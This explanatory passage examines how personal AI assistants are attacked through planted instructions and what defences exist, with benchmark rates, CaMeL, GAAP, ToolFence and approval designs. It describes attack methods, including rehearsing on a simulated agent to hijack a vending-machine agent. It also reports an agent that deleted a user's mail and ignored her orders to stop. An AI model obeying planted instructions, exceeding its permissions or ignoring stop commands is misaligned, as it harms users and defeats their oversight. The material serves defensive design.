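| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's collected attacks | Up to 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming tasks | Up to 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | One | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | Up to 200 | 78.6% |

GPT-Red can adapt its attacks to the model's responses. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, instead used 1,810 attacks selected from its contests in early 2026. The people who wrote them couldn't adapt them to Astra, which came out in September. The attacks covered programming, tool use and computer use, and tried to make the model steal or destroy data, break into a system or spend money.

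Astra's results matter for personal assistants because OpenAI launched dots on this model. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results also depend heavily on the test. If the 0.21% rate applied independently to each attempt, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. With Gray Swan's attacks, this happened 8.5% of the time. Astra's training with GPT-Red may explain only part of this gap, because the two tests also use different tasks.

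A newer or more expensive model is not always more resistant to planted instructions. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, which shares an underlying model with Claude Fable 5 (both from June 2026), had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. On programming and computer-use tests, however, it scored between two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. In the GPT-5.6 family, according to TechRepublic's figures, the cheapest model, Luna, let through slightly fewer indirect attacks (2.94%) than the flagship, Sol.

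Both companies released successors in November (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026; Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The older models' rates can't be applied to these successors or to Meta's Muse. An OpenClaw owner also has to consider which model handles the background runs. These happen 48 times a day, which makes a cheap model attractive, but they also expose the model to the most text by strangers.

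OpenAI's card describes another test, in a setting that resembles the social networks where AI agents post. An agent with a browsing task came across a message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol interacted with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra interacted with the board in 27% and never followed the instructions.

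A perfect score on all these tests would not solve all of Lena's problems. A false report of an attack in the city she is visiting contains no instruction for the model to resist. An assistant can also do damage by mistake. OpenAI tested Astra on office tasks it had deliberately made confusing. Even with a policy on when to ask the user, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 3.0% of cases.

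### The same model with different tools

A single score can hide large differences in how well a model resists attacks that arrive by different routes. OpenAI reported separate scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks through connectors, which are ready-made links to services such as mail, and through function calls, in which the model uses tools that a developer has defined. The security company NeuralTrust gives these scores as 1.000 and 0.910, meaning that Sol resisted every attack through connectors in this test, but 9% of those through function calls succeeded.

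An assistant like Lena's may use both. It might read her mail through a connector that the model's developer has tested thoroughly, and the local news through a tool that a volunteer wrote. The connector's score would give her no reason to trust the news tool.

By September OpenAI had dropped both tests because recent models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be useful. Replacing an easy test with a harder one makes sense, but a perfect score on the old test means only that the model resisted the attacks in that test.

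The gap is even larger for Claude Opus 4.6. Attackers never succeeded in 200 attempts when it worked on programming tasks, but usually succeeded within that many when it used a graphical interface. Muse and dots both have their own browsers, so the programming result may not predict how such assistants would behave on a hostile web page.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks can overstate how well it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues took published defences that had performed well on such tests and designed new attacks for each one. Most of the defences failed. A real attacker can also tailor attacks to a defence, because the company has to release it before the attacker chooses what to send.

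*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks persists in much stronger models. It tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed attacks, such as writing a request in code or as a role-play, worked at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. Most of the successes came from attacks in which another model rewrote the request after each refusal, usually within one or two rewrites.

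These were jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden help, so the rates don't apply to planted instructions. That user also sees every refusal and can respond to it, while a stranger who emails Lena may get no reaction and not know why the attack failed.

An attacker can practise on a simulated copy of an assistant before attacking the real one. OpenAI demonstrated this by using GPT-Red to attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and tested attacks on a simulated copy, where it could see which tools the agent used. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

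### Many attempts at a low success rate

Suppose that a planted instruction has a 0.1% chance of working each time Lena's assistant reads one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 works is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

An attacker who got one instruction into every background run would make 1,000 attempts in three weeks. But ordinary emails aren't attempts, so Lena's risk depends on how many attacks she receives. At one attack a week, the chance that at least one works within a year is about 5%.

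Real attempts are not independent. A single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 through the graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79% after eight, but in the test it was only 78.6% after 200. This is probably partly because some scenarios were easy to attack, while attacks on others almost always failed.

An average success rate of 0.1% can hide the same kind of difference between texts. It might mean that every planted text works once in 1,000 readings, or that one text in 1,000 works every time and the others never do. In the second case, an attacker who picks a text at random has only a 0.1% chance of success, even after sending it to Lena 1,000 times, but an attacker who has already found the text that works has to send it only once.

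Lena wouldn't notice the attacker searching for that text. The attacker could subscribe to the same assistant, give it an invented mailbox and try different wordings until one worked. Lena would receive only one email, and its chance of hijacking her assistant could be far above 0.1%.

Attacks on different users are also correlated, because many assistants run on the same model. A text that reliably hijacks one may hijack thousands, especially if the attacker posts it where assistants look for news. Even a text that works 0.1% of the time would hijack about 100 assistants if 100,000 read it. But so many attempts also give the provider a better chance of spotting the text and blocking it for everyone.

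### The value of a low success rate

The best argument for these defences is that they make attacks take more effort. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.77%, an attacker needs about 18 independent attempts for an even chance of success. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, the attacker needs about 330. The extra emails are easy to send, but each gives Lena or the provider another chance to notice the attack. Few attackers have anything as good as GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps separate from the models it releases. Most users are also not worth weeks of effort to a criminal, so a defence that stops crude mass attacks protects them from many of the attacks they are likely to face.

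Critics can reply that any remaining success rate is too high if the attacker can easily retry. Failed attempts on a private copy of the system use computing time but don't risk discovery. One success may be enough to copy Lena's mailbox, and she can't undo the leak. The standard defence against SQL injection doesn't weaken with repeated attempts, but no training method or classifier for language models offers that guarantee.

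Developers don't rely on the model alone. OpenAI combines model training with monitoring and other safeguards, and Meta's team designed Muse on the assumption that an attacker might take over the agent. TechRepublic recommends that ordinary software check every tool call against the user's permissions, and that a person approve payments, data exports and destructive actions.

The weight each argument deserves depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. If Lena's assistant could only write her a private summary of the news, she could reasonably accept an occasional hijacked summary because the assistant saves her time. If it can also search her mail and open any web address, a determined attacker needs only one success to expose a source. She then needs limits that hold even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

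## Which limits hold even when the model has been fooled?

To hold even when the model has been fooled, a limit has to be enforced outside the model, by ordinary software that works the same way whatever text the model has read. For example, if the mail tool has no function for deleting messages, a planted instruction cannot make the assistant delete one.

### Fewer permissions

Least privilege, an old principle of computer security, gives a program only the access its task requires. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a guide from an association of AI companies, explains that a planted instruction may do little in an assistant with a few narrow permissions but could expose private data in one with stored logins and access to all the user's files.

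Lena could apply the principle to each job separately. The part of her assistant that reads the news doesn't need to be logged in to anything. The part that watches for missed check-ins has to read the time of the last one but never has to change it. A morning summary needs only yesterday's mail, but a mailbox login usually lets the assistant read and change years of it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised, so the wrapper has to narrow the access further. According to Axios, Muse lets its users do some of this by limiting a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

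Ideally, the assistant would receive each permission just before using it and lose it right after. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as an open problem, partly because people want assistants for recurring work, such as updating a calendar every day. Lena's assistant runs in the background 48 times a day, so she would have to either keep renewing the same permissions or leave them in place.

### The Rule of Two

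Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an assistant that works without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrusted content.
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three properties, a person has to approve the actions, or the system needs another reliable way to check them. Property C includes making changes as well as communicating, so the rule also covers sabotage, which the trifecta leaves out.

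The table applies the rule to Lena's tasks.

| Task | A | B | C | Allowed without supervision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise public news while logged out of everything | Yes | No | Yes, it requests web pages | Yes |
| Show Lena a summary of her mail and calendar | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if it can't open links or load images |
| Alert a contact after missed check-ins | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it reads no mail or news |
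| Answer meeting requests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cancel the trip after a news report | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Lena could get more out of the rule by dividing her assistant into several small ones. She could also change which properties an assistant has during a session. Meta's example is an agent that browses the internet, then loses its ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because an instruction from a web page would still be in the context if the agent went back online.

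Shared notes can undo this separation, just as they can undo the isolation of background runs. Lena would therefore have to count every session that reads the news reader's notes as having property A.

The rule also permits some harmful designs. An assistant that reads the news and can write to Lena's sister, but has no access to Lena's accounts, has only A and C. Planted text could make it falsely tell the sister that Lena is hurt. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent misinformation or the assistant's own mistakes, and that it suits background work poorly when asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. Lena's check-in alert becomes such a case if it uses the news, because it then has all three properties and the person who should supervise it has stopped responding.

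### CaMeL: a plan made before any reading

Answering a meeting request takes all three properties, so the Rule of Two would have Lena approve every reply. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL in 2025 to do such tasks with fewer interruptions by separating the planning from the reading. Suppose that Lena asks her assistant to find a press officer's address in the latest email from a ministry and send that person her arrival time. CaMeL would handle this in five steps:

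1. A planning model receives Lena's request and a description of the available tools, but none of her mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The program fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email without showing it to the planning model.
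3. The interpreter passes the email to a second model, the quarantined model, which has no tools. This model has to return a particular type of value, in this case an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with labels that record where it came from and who may read it. Any value that the program calculates from the address gets the same labels.
5. Before the interpreter sends the message, it checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow only recipients whom Lena already trusts and have the interpreter ask her about anyone else.

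An instruction in the email to search the mailbox has no effect, because the program contains no search and the quarantined model can't start one. But planted text could still get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of the press officer's. Willison's 2023 design had this flaw, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. It had the two models but no labels, so it would have sent the message to the attacker. The labels in steps 4 and 5 are a form of information-flow tracking, which follows each piece of data through a program and checks where it may go.

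Dividing the work between two models can also help privacy. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model on Lena's own computer might be able to do it. The company that runs the planning model would then never receive her mail.

CaMeL's guarantee depends on good policies, which someone has to write and maintain. A policy that allows every address in Lena's contact list would also allow an attacker she once added as a source. Willison has struggled with such rules despite two decades of work on application security, so he is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about them.

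### Fewer finished tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" *AgentDojo*, a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, and 629 attack cases. Later tests by other teams support this claim for security but also show that CaMeL leaves many tasks unfinished. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) compared CaMeL with their own system of that name and with an unprotected agent. The table gives their results with Qwen3-max. In MCPTox, the attacker plants instructions in a tool's description, while AgentLAB spreads an attack over several records that the agent reads during a long task.

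| Protection | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | MCPTox attacks that succeeded | AgentLAB attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 38.1% | 76.3% |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0% | 12.3% | 35.2% |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0% | 6.1% | 29.4% |

CaMeL stopped every attack on AgentDojo but completed only about two thirds as many tasks as the unprotected agent. It also took about 13 times as long in a timed sample. With Llama 3.3 70B, the share of completed tasks fell from 59.8% to 37.1%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 tasks, compared with 59 for the SecureClaw system. Both teams were promoting rival systems and had to fit CaMeL into their own test set-ups, so it may perform better than their results suggest. Even so, in both tests CaMeL stopped every attack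 but completed fewer tasks than the system it was compared with.

The MCPTox column shows a limit of CaMeL's guarantee. CaMeL's planning model treats tool descriptions as trusted input, so an instruction planted in one can probably influence the plan itself. This matters to OpenClaw owners because a stranger may have written both the skill and its description.

CaMeL completes fewer tasks mainly because the planning model has to foresee every step without seeing any results. The tasks in *AgentDojo* are fairly easy to plan this way, since the user's request usually specifies the whole task. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests tasks that change along the way. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the protected agents built on GPT-4o completed far fewer of these tasks than the unprotected one, and that CaMeL completed none.

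Better models may or may not reduce CaMeL's loss in performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested an extended version of CaMeL with five models and found that the loss shrank as the models became more capable. But Stanley and colleagues found that the original CaMeL worked much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol than with the older GPT-5, so they used GPT-5 in their comparison. The original instructions to the planning model may suit the models of 2025 better.

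### Later versions of the idea

ToolFence lets the model call tools and read their results as usual, but checks each tool request before it runs. At the start, a separate model, which is given only the user's request and the tool descriptions, writes a list of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, where details such as the recipient may come from, the stage of the task at which the tool may be used, and how many times it may be used. If Lena asks the assistant to pay the bill in a certain file, it can make one payment to the account named in that file, but it can't pay an account named in an email.

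When the agent needs a permission that isn't on the list, another model reviews whether the task requires it. This review explains much of ToolFence's better task completion. When Li and colleagues removed it in one test under attack, completion fell from 44.3% to 35.8%. But the review also reintroduces a model that an attacker can mislead. In the AgentLAB tests, attackers sometimes made a harmful action look like a necessary step, and the model then approved permissions that were too broad.

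Delegating work between assistants creates a different gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the first to send Julie a summary of job applications on Slack. It got the data from a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent. An instruction planted in the database did not affect the first agent or the database agent. But the notification agent received the summary as part of its request, which it treated as trusted, so its planning model read the instruction and added an email to an outside address. Sending trusted requests and untrusted data through separate channels repairs this gap. In a larger test, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and in none with the repaired version. Lena would need this protection if she split her assistant into several smaller ones that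 exchange messages.

CaMeL's policies normally check one tool request at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about the whole plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check before the program runs. Their software turns the program into a map of all the paths it could take, and a model checker, a tool for proving properties of such maps, tests every path. Lena could use it for rules such as these:

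- Always (the assistant cancels a trip ⇒ Lena has approved it)
- Always (a check-in is overdue ⇒ eventually, the assistant asks a contact)

The first rule forbids something and the second requires something. The second kind of rule is useful for a dead man's switch because the switch's most serious failure is doing nothing. If a path through the program breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the planning model tries to repair the program. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It proves that the plan includes the alert, but not that the assistant will be running when the alert is due.

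### GAAP: permission for each item and recipient

Stanley and colleagues took a different approach in GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), which they introduced in April 2026. CaMeL mainly tries to stop untrusted content from choosing the assistant's actions. GAAP lets the attacker influence the actions but controls which private data can leave. Checking in for Lena's flight would work like this:

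1. Lena asks the assistant to check her in, without typing any private details. If she has to refer to one, she uses its name, such as "my passport number".
2. The model writes a plan in a simple language with only two kinds of instruction. One calls a tool, and the other chooses the next step.
3. When the plan needs the passport number, GAAP takes it from its own database and labels it. The model sees only the name of the item. If the number isn't there yet, GAAP asks Lena for it.
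4. Before the plan contacts the airline, GAAP works out which labelled items the request would disclose and looks for a saved permission for each pair of item and recipient. If there is none, it pauses and asks Lena, then saves her answer for next time unless she allows the disclosure only once.
5. GAAP records the disclosure in a log that it keeps between tasks.

The log is useful when a recipient sends data back. If Lena later tells the assistant to email the airline's confirmation to her sister, GAAP finds in the log that the airline has Lena's passport number. It labels the confirmation as possibly containing the number and asks Lena whether her sister may have it.

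GAAP relies on short descriptions of each service, called annotations, that specify who receives the data in a request and which details the service might return later. They let GAAP ask whether one file may go to one address, where it might otherwise ask whether the email service may have everything on Lena's computer. Stanley and colleagues say each service takes only minutes to annotate and suggest that volunteers could maintain a public library of annotations.

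Permissions that pair each item with a recipient fit contextual integrity better than Lena's list of approved contacts. She could let the assistant tell her sister, but not her editor, about a hospital scan. The labels should also catch many hints. If the assistant used a health record to decide that a hotel room needs a refrigerator, the request would carry the record's label even though it doesn't mention an illness.

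When a plan's next step depends on a private value, GAAP also applies that value's label to every instruction on either branch until the branches meet again. An attacker who tried to learn a login code from the order in which the assistant visits ten web pages would trigger a permission check, because the choice of page depends on the code. When GAAP blocks a request, the plan continues with an error that carries the same labels, so the refusal itself doesn't reveal the data.

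### GAAP's guarantee and its price

GAAP's guarantee covers an attacker who can read everything the model receives, control everything it produces and run some of the outside services. This attacker can learn only the private data that Lena has agreed to share with the model's provider or with those services. The guarantee holds only if GAAP's own software works correctly, the annotations are accurate and Lena keeps private details out of her requests. GAAP doesn't hide the requests themselves or when she makes them.

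GAAP also doesn't prevent harmful actions that disclose nothing new. A planted instruction could make the assistant delete a file or send an approved contact a false message. CaMeL does more against such attacks, and Stanley and colleagues suggest combining GAAP with similar systems.

GAAP's developers tested seven attacks on 20 tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol. All seven worked on some tasks when the agent had no protection. Five still worked on some tasks when a second model judged each tool request, and also when an isolated model wrote the rules in advance. None worked against GAAP. The developers built their own test because existing ones put private data directly in the request. They left CaMeL out of the privacy comparison.

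GAAP completed about as many *AgentDojo* tasks as an unprotected agent and 10% fewer on *AgentDyn*. It does better than CaMeL because, with the user's permission, a plan can return some results to the model, which then writes a new plan. Every request in the new plan carries the labels of those results. Some failures came from instructions that the model had written too early. In one task, a shop asked for a one-time code and a second attempt at payment, but the plan had already ruled out retrying. These completion rates also assume that the user approves every disclosure, so Lena's assistant would finish fewer tasks if she refused some.

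| Average per task | Unprotected agent | GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the model | $0.18 | $0.51 |
| Time | 28 seconds | 188 seconds |

The cost per task is the total cost of both benchmarks divided by their 157 tasks. If each of Lena's 48 daily background runs were the size of an average benchmark task, her bill would rise from about $9 to $25 a day, although a run that finds nothing should cost much less.

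GAAP also takes up the user's time. In a series of 100 tasks, the user had to answer an average of 1.5 questions per task. Without saved permissions, the average would have been 3.8. One early task required 57 questions without saved permissions and seven with them. People may not read so many requests carefully, and when a task runs in the background at three in the morning, nobody is there to answer. The task then waits, which is fine for a flight check-in due at noon but bad for an urgent alert. Lena could reduce this risk by approving the contents of her alert in advance.

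### Muse's isolated machine and hidden credentials

Meta's product Muse applies several of these ideas. Sheasha, who works on it, describes its virtual machine as two separate zones. The agent, its tools and the user's working files are in a container with its own file system and restricted access to the rest of the machine. Even a program with full control of the container has few rights outside it. Meta keeps logins and other sensitive services in the zone outside the container because it expects the agent to process untrusted content.

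When Meta's Muse agent tries to contact a connected service, the request goes through Sentinel. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) explains that Sentinel follows an existing policy if one covers the action and otherwise asks the user. If the request is approved, Sentinel adds the real login token as the request leaves the machine, so the agent never holds the token. Anthropic's account of containing its own agents explains that such designs work because attackers can't steal credentials from a place that never holds them.

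Hiding a token prevents its theft but not its misuse. A hijacked agent can't copy Lena's mail login to an attacker, who could otherwise use it for months. But it can still send Sentinel a request to search her mail, and if she has approved mail searches, Sentinel will add the token and let the request through. The single-use card numbers from the payment company Stripe have the same limit. A thief can't reuse a number after the first purchase, but that purchase may itself be the wrong one.

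This description of the design comes entirely from Meta, and the outside evidence is mixed. According to Columbus, the September flaw in the Mac app left the cloud protections intact. However, the app can also read local files, messages and notes if the user allows it, and the cloud container doesn't protect a token stolen from the Mac. In VentureBeat's own test, Muse added a row to a live Google spreadsheet in nine seconds, but VentureBeat didn't test whether Sentinel would stop a leak. NebuSec tested that in November, and its malicious page got chats past Sentinel and then reached the stored logins.

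The November attack shows that limits enforced outside the model can still fail. Sentinel doesn't rely on the model's judgment, but it does have to sort requests correctly, and the container's isolation has to be free of exploitable faults. Meta pays up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user, which gives researchers a reason to keep looking for them.

### OpenAI's link check

A fooled agent can leak a secret by opening a web address that contains it, so OpenAI first checks whether that exact address was already public. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites isn't enough. A trusted site may forward visitors elsewhere, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people stop reading them.

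A separate program, like a search engine's crawler, collects addresses from the open web without access to anyone's conversations. The agent can automatically open any address in that collection. An address that an attacker has just built from the name of one of Lena's sources won't be there, so the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI uses the same mechanism in its Atlas browser and in Deep Research, and may show the user the exact information that a link would send. OpenAI asks for confirmation of every link to websites that have asked it not to catalogue them.

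OpenAI claims only that the check stops an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the web address. The page may still contain false claims or planted instructions. The announcement gives no figures on how many leaks the check stops or how many harmless links it delays.

By design, the check also doesn't cover leaks through the choice of page, because it looks at each address on its own and the collection can include an attacker's pages. GAAP's labels on choices would catch these leaks.

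The check could also delay access to breaking news. An article published four minutes ago may not be in the collection yet, so Lena's assistant might be unable to open the first report of an attack without asking her. The assistant could wait until the article's address is added, or look for the story on a page already in the collection, such as the newspaper's front page.

### When the next step depends on the news

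Lena's rule about attacks works with CaMeL only if she can say in advance what should happen. The planning model could write a program that fetches articles from three news sites and has the quarantined model answer "attack", "no attack" or "unclear". If the answer is "attack", the program reserves a refundable seat home and asks Lena whether to cancel the trip. For either of the other answers, it stops. An article that contains an instruction to forward her mail can't make the program do it, because the program has no step that forwards mail.

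But an article that falsely reports an attack still works. The quarantined model returns "attack", and the interpreter correctly follows the branch that Lena's rule prescribes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They studied it in agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. These agents' plans often include a step to close cookie notices, so an attacker can put a fake notice inside an advertisement and lead the agent to a hostile website. The attacker only supplies a false observation where the plan branches, without adding any steps to the plan.

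The other difficulty is news that the plan doesn't cover. If a flood closes the airport, a program that checks only for attacks will finish without doing anything. Lena could add more branches, as Foerster and colleagues did. Their plans for computer tasks averaged about 40 branches and 213 lines, compared with about four branches and 52 lines for CaMeL's plans on *AgentDojo*. Even so, the system retained at most 57% of the performance of the leading models. Web pages and office programs vary in fairly predictable ways, but Lena values the news largely because she can't predict it.

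GAAP handles surprises better because the model can read about the flood and write a new plan, but this freedom also makes false news more dangerous. Cancelling a flight sends the airline a booking number that it already has and that Lena has allowed it to receive. Because this discloses nothing new, GAAP wouldn't ask her. A false report could therefore lead the assistant to cancel the whole trip without leaking anything, and GAAP's guarantee would still hold.

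CaMeLoT's first rule would close this gap, since the assistant couldn't cancel a trip under any plan without Lena's approval. The assistant could still decide how to respond to unexpected news, but a short list of actions would be allowed only when a fixed condition was met. If Lena is on a plane and can't give approval, though, the assistant can't cancel anything, even if the report is true and a refund deadline passes.

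### Labels don't show what is true

Like the source records for notes, information-flow labels can prove that a claim came from a certain newspaper's website, but not that it is true. A policy could require reports from two different websites before the assistant acts, but the labels don't show whether the second newspaper did its own reporting.

Even a request from the user may contain a false claim. In one set of tests, ToolFence allowed five of 285 unauthorised actions, all in the same task. The user's request gave an account number for a "new landlord", but the account belonged to the attacker. ToolFence correctly traced the number to the user, who had been deceived before the assistant was involved.

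Since no label can settle whether a report is true, Lena still has to keep the assistant's actions small and reversible. She might have ordinary software enforce these limits after an unconfirmed report of an attack:

- one message a day to her sister, with fixed wording that calls the report unconfirmed
- one refundable reservation at a time, for up to $300
- no cancellation without her answer

The software would fill in only the city, the time and a link. In one day, a false report could cause at most a worrying message and a $300 hold on Lena's card, whatever the model concluded from it. An attacker who did this every day for a week could trigger seven messages, so the software should also stop after two or three and wait for her.

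These limits apply to true reports too. If the first message of the day was about a false alarm and a real attack followed that evening, the software would block the message about the attack. Lena could allow a second message, but an attacker could then trigger a second one too.

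## How much do user approvals, private computing and data rules protect?

Lena's assistant is allowed to reserve a seat home without asking her, but it needs her approval to cancel the trip. The approval request protects her only if she sees it in time, reads it and can tell from it that something is wrong. Otherwise, her protection depends on whether she can stop the assistant and how much of her data other people can read.

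### What Muse and dots ask about

According to Meta, Sentinel asks the user when Muse needs approval for an email or a purchase. The agent doesn't control Sentinel, so a hijacked model can't simply skip the question.

Keverenge reports that a dot uses read-only tools when it looks for ways to help in the background. Users can add Custom Rules that forbid an action or require approval for it, and they must always do some tasks themselves, such as changing a password. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's example of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. Approval works well here because the tester knew what he was owed and could answer an hour later without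 losing anything.

Purchases get a stricter check. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase, for example with a face or fingerprint scan. The payment network issues a substitute card number, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real one. Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed.

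Such a screen shows Lena what she is buying but not necessarily why. If a false report of an attack leads the assistant to book a seat, the flight, price and card will all be correct, so she would also need to see the report. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should write the approval request based on the action itself, because a hijacked model could describe forwarding her mail to a stranger as routine filing.

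### Why people stop reading

Amazon's programming agent, Kiro, offers some evidence of how people respond to permission requests. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) examined one week of interactive sessions in its command-line version. The agent stopped to ask permission for about 15.8% of its tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of these requests, so they refused fewer than five of every 1,000 tool calls. In 13.4% of sessions, the user had turned off approvals from the start.

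Most requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. The usage figures also come from a company introducing a new feature, and they cover programmers, not people managing their mail. To measure carelessness, an experiment would have to include a harmful request among ordinary ones and count how many people approved it. The sessions with approvals turned off are more worrying, because those users would not have seen a harmful request.

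People may also want an assistant to save them effort but still ask before every decision. Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi (2025), in *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy*, held focus groups with 11 experts and 26 potential users about an imaginary assistant that manages privacy settings. Participants liked that it would save them from reading disclosures and repeatedly making choices about cookies. But the users also wanted it to make no decision without their approval, which would bring back much of the work. All the users came from one Dutch law faculty and its contacts, and they were responding to a description, so they might behave differently with a real product.

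An assistant that asks for approval less often can protect Lena better. Suppose she gets 20 requests a day and carefully reads only two. If one of the 20 is harmful, she has a 10% chance of reading it. If software instead handles the routine requests and passes her only two a day, she can read both. Even if it wrongly approves one in five harmful requests, she sees the other 80%.

In outline, Kiro's new feature applies fixed rules first, then has another model review any action they don't cover. The model approves the action, blocks it or asks the user. In a week of use inside Amazon, rules settled about 70% of actions and the model referred about 2% of the rest to a person, or about six questions per 1,000 actions. These users are a different group from the one that received 158 requests, however. An attacker may also be able to mislead the reviewing model, as happened with ToolFence.

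Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, a guide to the French company's own agent, suggests a simpler rule. Users can let the agent call familiar read-only functions without asking, but should approve deletions manually until they are confident in them. Lena could apply this rule without trusting a second model's judgment. However, reading can also expose data if the tool that reads can open any web address.

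### Requests that arrive at night

When OpenAI released an earlier agent, Operator, Futurism objected that requiring users to confirm important steps undercut the idea of an agent that acts on its own. Techlicious sees the same weakness in Muse, Gemini Spark and ChatGPT's agent mode. The problem is worse for background runs, because they are meant for times when the user is busy or away.

If requests arrive evenly around the clock and Lena sleeps for eight hours, a third of them arrive while she is asleep and wait an average of four hours for her to wake. If background requests expired after 30 minutes, as they do under Grok Bot's rule, about 94% of the night's requests would expire, leaving only those from the last half hour before she wakes. An expired invoice request is a nuisance, but a refund deadline might pass before she wakes.

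On its help page for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI describes a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on certain websites, and warns that its safeguards don't remove all the risks. Users can't supervise an agent this way while they are asleep.

Lena could instead approve some actions in advance. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually let their agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Advance approval gives her time to think, but she has to decide without knowing what will happen. That is acceptable for a refundable reservation of up to $300, but much less so for cancelling a trip.

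### The deleted inbox

Even when a user notices an AI agent's mistake, they may struggle to stop it. In February 2026, Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent started deleting her mail against her wishes and didn't obey her orders to stop. Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems act as people intend. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety* reported that she had to scramble to stop the agent, and that she called the episode a "rookie mistake".

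It isn't clear how much she lost, because the headline reports that the agent deleted her inbox, while the opening sentence describes her trying to prevent that. She blames how she used the agent, which may be fair. But most people who get a personal assistant will know far less about such systems than she does, so a product for the general public has to withstand rookie mistakes.

When a user types an order to stop into a chat, the model receives it only as more text and may misinterpret it. Depending on the settings, the wrapper may not deliver the order until the current task ends. An earlier instruction to ask before acting can also disappear when the wrapper condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limit.

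### Stopping and undoing

A stop button should therefore work without the model's cooperation. Lena would need it to do three things:

1. The wrapper refuses all further tool requests and cancels any that are waiting.
2. The scheduler suspends background runs, so that the assistant doesn't resume the task half an hour later.
3. The mail service and other connected services withdraw the assistant's access, in case someone has copied its logins.

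The third step is easier if the assistant signs in under its own identity, because Lena can then lock it out without locking herself out. OpenAI's measures for its own persistent agents include separate agent identities and trusted services that control the agents from outside.

Some of these controls already exist. Ortiz describes a new activity view in the ChatGPT app, where users can watch, stop or redirect a dot's background work. ChatGPT agent also has a page for pausing or deleting scheduled tasks. But Lena can use these controls only after she notices the problem. If an assistant deletes two messages a second and she needs three minutes to react, she loses 360 messages. A limit of 20 deletions an hour, built into the mail tool, would reduce the loss to 20.

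The mail tool could also make every deletion reversible by moving messages to a folder that the assistant can't empty. A ten-minute delay on most outgoing mail would let her withdraw a mistake. Sent messages are harder to undo. A second email can correct a false statement, but if the first one named a source, her editor would still know the name.

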